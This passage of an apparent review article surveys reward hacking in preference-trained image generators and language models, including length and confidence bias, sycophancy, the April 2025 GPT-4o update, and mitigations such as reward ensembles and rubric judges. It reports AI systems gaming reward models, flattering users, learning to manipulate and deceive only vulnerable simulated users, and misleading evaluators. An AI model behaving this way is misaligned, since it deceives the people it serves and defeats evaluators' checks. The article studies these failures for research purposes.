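Chen and colleagues say that this removes the judge's bias. But the first stage uses no human labels that separate biased scores from fair ones, so it may instead move the target towards pictures that FLUX already makes, which would leave less to gain from a glossy style that FLUX rarely uses. Either way, the learned vector worked better than hand-picked words in their tests.

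The last two rows of the table allow a fair comparison because both methods reached the same HPSv2.1 and GenEval scores. D²-Align covered nearly twice as many styles by the benchmark's measure and kept more variety in faces, layout and tone. This suggests that HPSv2.1 can rise by 0.033 without reducing variety. The comparison is weaker evidence about higher scores, where Flow-GRPO did most of its damage and for which Chen and colleagues report no D²-Align results. D²-Align also scored slightly lower on GenEval than untrained FLUX, and its developers also designed the diversity benchmark.

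### Gender and race

Optimizing an image for a preference score can also change who appears in it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and Harvard, measured this without reinforcement learning. It used ReNO, which adjusts the generator's random starting noise over 100 steps to raise the score of a single image, leaving the generator's weights unchanged.

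The first experiment used everyday prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza", with three fast image generators. A classifier labelled images from before and after optimisation as neutral or as containing some degree of sexual content. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images with sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The area of exposed skin also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The images included undressing, sexualised poses and nudity, none of which the prompts had requested. Some of the pictures in PickScore's training data were explicit, which may partly explain this.

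The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular apparent race, then optimised that noise for each score. The table gives the percentage of images in each group that showed a person classified as White after optimisation. The last row is a control whose reward depends only on fine detail in the image and involves no training data.

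| Score | Started as Black | Started as Asian | Started as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 83.7 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 40.1 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 30.6 | 78.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7 | 15.6 | 63.6 |
| Control | 10.4 | 15.0 | 90.3 |

Maximising HPSv2 or ImageReward scores turned more than 80% of the Black subjects White. Minimising them reduced the figure to between 21% and 24%, so the change was not just a side effect of disturbing the noise. PickScore did not show the same bias. Maximising it turned fewer Black subjects White than the control did, and turned 16% of White subjects Black.

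One weakness of the method is that the starting noise was unusual, because the researchers had to search for noise that made the generator draw, say, a Black doctor from a neutral prompt. Such images may revert easily to the generator's usual output. The control addresses this only in part, because it may not have disturbed the noise as much as HPSv2 did. Another weakness is that the classifier measured only apparent race. It compared CLIP embeddings of the generated people with average embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own race, and CLIP has biases of its own.

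In a third experiment, which involved no optimisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of similar images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, whether the prompt used a favourable word or an unfavourable one such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, images tended to score higher when they showed the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

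If a group of images for "a doctor" shows people of different races, GRPO would on average give larger advantages to the images of White doctors, because HPSv2 tends to rank them higher. Repeated updates could then shift the generator towards White doctors for every user. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not train a generator, so the size of that shift is unknown. Chen and colleagues trained one on HPSv2.1 and found that its faces converged, but they do not report the race of the faces.

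## What language models learn to exploit when trained on preference scores

A language model can often raise its preference score by writing more, sounding certain or agreeing with the user. Unlike an image generator's garish colours, many of these habits are hard to notice in a single example, so researchers have designed experiments to measure them.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse reply.

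To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens always score 0 and answers of about 200 tokens always score 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the average within each bin stays the same.

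They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on an answer's length and a target length *L*:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 regardless of its content. The win rates in the table compare each trained model with the model before PPO. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the comparisons.

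| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Answer length after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

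Nearly all the gain in reward on WebGPT came from longer answers. The gain on Stack depended less on length, probably because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the win rates. When the researchers sampled eight WebGPT answers from the original model and kept the longest, the result averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Training on length therefore improved the answers somewhat by these judges' standards. It is more troubling that training with a reward model learned from thousands of comparisons worked no better than training on length alone.

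The WebGPT comparisons favoured long answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model had low confidence on most pairs during training. Most of its high-confidence predictions favoured the longer answer, as did most of its high-confidence mistakes. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from noisy data.

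Balancing the data did not reliably remove the bias. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes three controls that later researchers built specifically for length. ODIN trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. A revised AlpacaEval benchmark statistically adjusts win rates for length, and a variant of DPO subtracts a length penalty from the reward.

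Some newer reward models make the opposite mistake and penalize longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An older model based on the DeBERTa network did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. A policy trained on one of these models could learn to leave out explanation that the reader needs.

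### Certainty, and the side effects of a length penalty

Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and compared their scores with those of direct answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%.

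Training on preference scores therefore rewards a language model for sounding confident, and a length penalty can strengthen that incentive. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the newer reward models. In some runs they subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table shows averages over four runs for each setting.

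| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a correct answer carries a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish them. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same with the penalty, and a developer who tested only that and the length of the answers would have considered the penalty a success.

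Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a penalty stops one exploit from raising the reward, training reinforces another that is correlated with it. Hedging takes extra words, so dropping it avoids the penalty and also raises the score from a reward model that marks down expressions of doubt. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

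The usual measurements of length bias can mislead too. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four newer models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more when training with GRPO.

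### Formatting and familiar style

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts surface features such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that produce bold type. Counting makes these biases easy to detect, but only if someone thinks to look for them.

Other reward-model preferences aren't tied to an obvious feature of the text. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then checked whether that difference predicted the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. A reward model can therefore score text somewhat higher or lower when it resembles a particular model's writing. The experiment doesn't prove that style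 caused the difference in scores, because some of those models may also write better answers.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief or praising weak work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the human preference comparisons that Anthropic had used for training.

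GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the human choice from those labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. With these few labels, the model predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

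No single feature had a large effect. The strongest, with a weight of 0.24, raised the probability of winning from 50% to about 56%. People in this dataset preferred agreement only slightly.

The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions on the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe, because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

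Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user gave no opinion. They then added a correct or incorrect suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model preferred the answer that matched the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a correct user | Agreed with a mistaken user |
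|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork on Llama, 8 billion | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork on Qwen, 8 billion | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI on Llama, 8 billion | 99.6% | 58.3% |

An ideal reward model would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. Any mention of an answer seems to disrupt the DeBERTa model, which abandoned the right answer in 40% of cases even when the suggestion was correct, so its errors are not simply sycophancy. The AllenAI model is more clearly sycophantic, because it nearly always agrees with a correct user and still agrees with a mistaken one more than half the time.

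The relation between length and agreement also depends on the situation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses generally received higher sycophancy ratings. For users who wanted flattery, the relation reversed because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. The audit could not determine whether long replies contained more flattery or the automatic judges rated them higher because of their length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement in such conversations, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

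All these experiments depend on a researcher's definition of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how sycophancy is measured and found that current research does not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small bias. Their argument starts from the policy that would maximise the reward with a KL penalty of strength β:

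$$\pi^\star(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose every reply that agrees with a false belief scores δ higher than every reply that corrects it. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a δ of 0.1 means people prefer the agreeing reply only 52.5% of the time. But if β is 0.04 and the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 3.05, and the trained model agrees 75% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and replies differ in other ways that affect their scores.

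In general, training makes agreement more common if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When the KL penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing their average rewards. When it is weak, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can raise this average enough that training increases agreement even if corrections have a higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

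This split helps explain an apparently inconsistent result from Sharma and colleagues. Selecting responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including tailoring feedback to what the user hoped to hear. Whether sycophancy rises or falls overall depends on the prompts and on the replies the starting model tends to write.

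Sycophancy also has sources other than preference scores. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at different stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer, because a user's suggestion can have a considerable effect on a model without changing its answer. For example, a suggestion might lower the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 45% and raise that of a wrong one from 20% to 35%, which would leave the correct answer the more probable of the two.

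Models trained only to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. They rarely gave in to a user who objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training showed this habit, including those given supervised tuning but no preference training. Preference scores may therefore reinforce the habit, but they cannot be its only cause. The supervised examples might come from models that already had it.

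### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

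Adding user ratings as a new reward signal can reverse the ranking of two replies. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average, the candid reply scores higher until user ratings make up about 29% of the total. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, although the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

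OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model liked it. That trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was likely to share its bias. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data.

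In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI does not give the weights of the signals in either account, or report an experiment that removed only the user ratings. It presents its explanation as an early assessment and says that changes to memory and training data may also have contributed. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's tests, but weaker evidence of how much user ratings contributed to the problem.

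### Manipulation of receptive users

To study what could happen if developers trained on user feedback more directly, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

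A model can learn to manipulate only vulnerable users because conversations contain clues about who they are. In an invented example, 2% of users are vulnerable. A manipulative reply earns 1 point from them and −1 from anyone else, while an honest reply earns 0.5 from everyone. The average reward is 0.50 if the model is honest with everyone, −0.96 if it manipulates everyone, and 0.51 if it manipulates only the vulnerable users. Manipulating only those users doubles the reward in their conversations but raises the average by just 0.01, so a developer watching the average would notice almost nothing. Spot checks could also miss the behaviour, because a random sample of 50 conversations would include no vulnerable user 36% of the time.

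The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find this strategy when the feedback rewards it. The users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real people would reward a model for manipulating them.

### The dispute over persuasion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks themselves, which were answering questions about long stories and writing programs. They presented this as an unintended effect of standard training, whereas earlier experiments had used rewards designed to be exploitable.

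Other researchers later examined the code for the story task, in which the model chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, which in most cases removed the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could judge only how convincing the argument sounded. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the original model had scored about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after. When the researchers repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

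The researchers then corrected the setup for one version of the story task by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

In a further run, the researchers kept the newer model and answer format but again withheld the story text. Accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text alone therefore did not reproduce the original effect, so the older model or its answer format must also have contributed.

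Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software. They said they deliberately withheld the story from one of their reward models because people with limited time cannot check a long article either. They stand by their conclusion but accept that researchers can disagree about what counts as unintended. Their critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither restriction.

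The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming models, although they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The remaining, narrower claim is that a model may learn to argue persuasively for wrong answers when neither it nor its judge has the information needed to find the right one. The story experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect when both have that information, and the programming result still needs an independent test.

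### Which errors a reader can see

Wang and colleagues classify wordiness, sycophancy and high-contrast image artefacts as surface features that correlate with high scores without improving the output. Some are much easier for people to detect than others.

| Exploit | Visible in one output? | What a reliable check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Garish colours or extra limbs | Yes | A look at the picture |
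| The same face or style for different prompts | No | Many images side by side |
| Long answers or heavy formatting | Yes, though the extra text may be useful | A comparison with a shorter answer |
| A confident wrong answer | Only to someone who knows the subject | The correct answer or a source |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Rarely to that user | The same question without the user's opinion |
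| Manipulation of a few users | Rarely to those users | Conversations with those users in particular |

If a reward model gives a high score to a picture with a malformed hand, new human comparisons can correct the error fairly easily, because most people would mark the picture down. A persuasive wrong answer, however, can fool the annotators who provide the comparisons as well as the reward model. More labels of the same kind would then reinforce the reward model's mistake, unless the annotators have the time and sources to check the answer.

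It also matters whether people judge outputs for their own prompts. This was an advantage for Pick-a-Pic, whose users judged images for prompts they had written. Shapira and colleagues suspect it is a disadvantage for factual questions, because a person who writes a question that contains a misconception is likely to prefer the answer that shares it. They therefore expect reward models trained on users' judgements of their own conversations to be more sycophantic than those trained on independent judgements, but they have not tested this.

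## Reward models that are harder to exploit

A policy can exploit only the errors in its reward model, so researchers have tried to remove those errors or make them harder to reach. They have combined several reward models, used ones that compare images or apply written criteria, retrained reward models while the policy learns, and built larger ones.

### Combining several judges

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels part of the error. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error. Part of the error, with variance *s*², is common to all the models, and the rest, with variance *p*², is independent for each one. The average of *k* models then has an error variance of

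$$s^2 + \frac{p^2}{k}$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example with normal errors, where quality and error each had a variance of 1, the best of 1,000 outputs had an average quality of 2.29. Five models with fully independent errors would raise that to 2.96. If the models shared half of their error variance, five would raise it to 2.56, and adding more could not raise it above 2.65.

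In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles, or groups of reward models, on a language model. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a gold reward model with seven billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, which differed only in their random seed. The seed set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

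They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

In an invented example, one of the five models greatly overrates answer B.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 |
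| Mean | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The mean favours B because of a single faulty model, while the other two rules favour A. The experiment showed the same weakness in the mean. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the gold reward fell with the mean when the labels were noisy, but never with the lowest-score rule or the penalty. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

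Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of its improvement. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, compared with 20% under the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean therefore seems to move the policy towards outputs that only some of the models overrate.

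Random label flips are a gentler test than real annotators, who often err in a consistent direction, for instance by favouring responses that agree with them. Five models trained on the same annotators' labels would probably all learn that preference, so the penalty for disagreement between models would be close to zero. Ensembles also take extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out, although Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five members.

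Developers of image generators more often combine different kinds of judge, as RePrompt does with ImageReward and GPT-4V. Such judges should share fewer errors, but their scores can be hard to balance. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on PickScore and a text-reading program together. It reached 91% accuracy on requested text, but its PickScore fell slightly, from 21.70 before this training to 21.60, so it had in effect learned only from the text-reading program.

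### Comparing images instead of scoring them

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking partly to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny score gaps into what they call an illusory advantage.

In the invented example below, the scores are close together in one group of images and widely spaced in the other. The judge then adds 0.004 to image 1's score for unrequested richer colour.

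| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close scores | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.306 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantages with the colour bonus | 0.00 | −1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Wide scores | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantages with the colour bonus | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.44 | 1.36 |

The bonus has little effect when the scores are far apart, but when they are close, it keeps the worst image from getting a strong negative advantage. A generator that trains on many groups with close scores will therefore learn the judge's small biases quickly.

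The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO to observe the effect. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the reward kept rising, but the images collapsed at around step 160 and became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits the explanation.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group of *G*, and the reward for image *i* is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

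$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

A group of eight images needs 28 pairwise comparisons instead of eight scores. In a timing test, this raised the time spent computing rewards from three to seven seconds per training step.

The table gives percentages for FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench and GenEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the UniGenBench images. In a check of 400 judgements, 83% matched the majority of five human annotators.

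| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to win rates being more spread out than scores. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. For four images ranked in order, the win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages that the evenly spaced scores in the example produced.

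Win rates remove the effect of outliers. In a group of eight images, one very high score can earn an advantage of up to 2.65, but with win rates the top image in a consistent ranking always gets 1.53. The fifth row of the table isolates the effect of win rates because it keeps UnifiedReward as the judge. Switching to win rates added 0.70 of the 5.84 points that separate Pref-GRPO from training on UnifiedReward scores. The other 5.14 came with the change to a judge that compares two images directly. In the paper's example images, win rates alone also removed much of the drift toward dark images, which may have little effect on UniGenBench scores because the benchmark tests content.

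A consistent bias in the judge can still distort the reward. If the judge always prefers the glossier of two images, the glossiest image wins every comparison and receives the largest advantage. Flipping 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92, but random errors, unlike a consistent bias, do not push the generator in any one direction.

### Scoring against written rules

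*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single reward score with a weighted list of written rules. A developer can see which rules an image satisfies, whereas a win rate does not show why an image won.

The motivating example is a prompt for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person the prompt had not mentioned, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. DiNa-LRM, which was trained on many of the same human choices as HPSv3, also led a generator to add people. The preference for people may therefore come from those human choices, in which case combining the two reward models would not correct it.

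The method learns its rules from only 256 pairs of images:

1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, judges whether each image satisfies each rule. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices, and the program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
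4. Gemini studies pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The process runs for ten rounds.

For pair *i*, let $\Delta s_{ij}$ be the preferred image's score on rule *j* minus the rejected image's. The regression minimises

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

The first part penalizes each rule's weight in proportion to its size, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero. The second part is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the rule scores.

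On MMRB2, a benchmark of expert choices between images, the rules matched the experts' choice 62.5% of the time and HPSv3 59.4%. HPSv3 did better on its own test set, with 74.0% against 63.9% for the rules. The next table shows Kao and colleagues' results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward. AutoRule, a method they adapted from language models, also uses written rules but weights them all equally. All the rules come from HPSv3's data. UniGenBench++ is an extended version of UniGenBench.

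| Reward | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 62.7 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |

AutoRule came within 0.7 points of the full method on every test except the short TIIF prompts. Most of the full method's advantage over HPSv3 on the other tests therefore came from using written rules, rather than from learning which rules to keep and how to weight them.

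For each of 20 prompts, thirty people also chose the best of four images, one from each row of the table. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points, is what 600 independent choices would give. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only 20 prompts, but the lead is wide enough that it probably reflects a real preference.

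Applying the rules takes 20 calls to the vision-language model per image. As with VisionReward's weighted sum, high scores on some rules can offset a low score on another. The weights reproduce whatever the 256 human choices favoured, though a developer can read the rules and delete a bad one.

### Reasons before scores

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that writes its reasons before giving any score. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters, rates an image from 1 to 4 on its match to the request, its physical and visual quality, and any lettering the prompt asks for.

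Datasets of human choices seldom include reasons, so the researchers had a larger model supply them:

1. They show a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL two images, tell it which one people preferred, and ask it to justify that choice.
2. They give the same model the written reasons without the answer and ask which image is better. About 72% of the justifications lead back to the human choice, and they discard the others.
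3. The large model uses the surviving reasons as hints while it scores each image separately.
4. The small model learns to write the reasons and scores without the answer.

The mathematical basis is a lower bound on how well the small model predicts a human choice *y* between two images for a prompt, together written *x*. With *z* for the reasons, *q* for the large model that knows the answer and *P* for the small one that does not,

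$$\log P(y|x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(y|x,z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,P(z|x)\big)$$

Step 2 raises the first term by keeping reasons that predict the choice, and Step 4 lowers the second term by training the small model to write similar reasons.

Wang, Wei and colleagues say that step 2 removes hallucinated reasons, but their prompt for it contains only the request and the written evaluation, with no images. A made-up complaint about distorted lettering would pass as long as it supported the image people chose. The method could also hide a bias. If people chose a picture because it was glossy, the large model may give a more respectable reason, and the small model would learn to do the same.

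The small judge still worked better as a training reward than the large model it learned from. MultiReward in the table is an existing reward that returns only a number. The UniGenBench++ total is normally the average of ten category scores. The reported totals for the untrained generators match that average, but several totals for the trained generators are higher, so the table includes both the reported total and the average.

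| Reward | FLUX.1-dev, reported | FLUX.1-dev, average of categories | SD 3.5 Medium, reported | SD 3.5 Medium, average of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| MultiReward | 60.1 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 66.5 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| RationalRewards, 8 billion | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

The order at the top is the same either way, but the gains are smaller. The researchers attribute the difference between the two Qwen judges to stability, because an untrained vision-language model may give quite different scores to similar images.

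The RationalRewards paper also argues that a judge which must justify each score is harder to fool. Its evidence is training curves and example pictures in which quality kept improving with RationalRewards but deteriorated with rewards that return a single number. However, Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for lettering fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though the judge rates lettering. On FLUX the same score rose from 32.2 to 52.6, so the judge can reward correct lettering, but asking for a separate justification did not guarantee an improvement.

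### Retraining the judge during training

If the reward model stays fixed, the generator can keep finding and exploiting the model's errors throughout training. Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, updates the reward model along with the generator. It needs reference images, and the researchers made eight per prompt with Qwen-Image, a separate generator.

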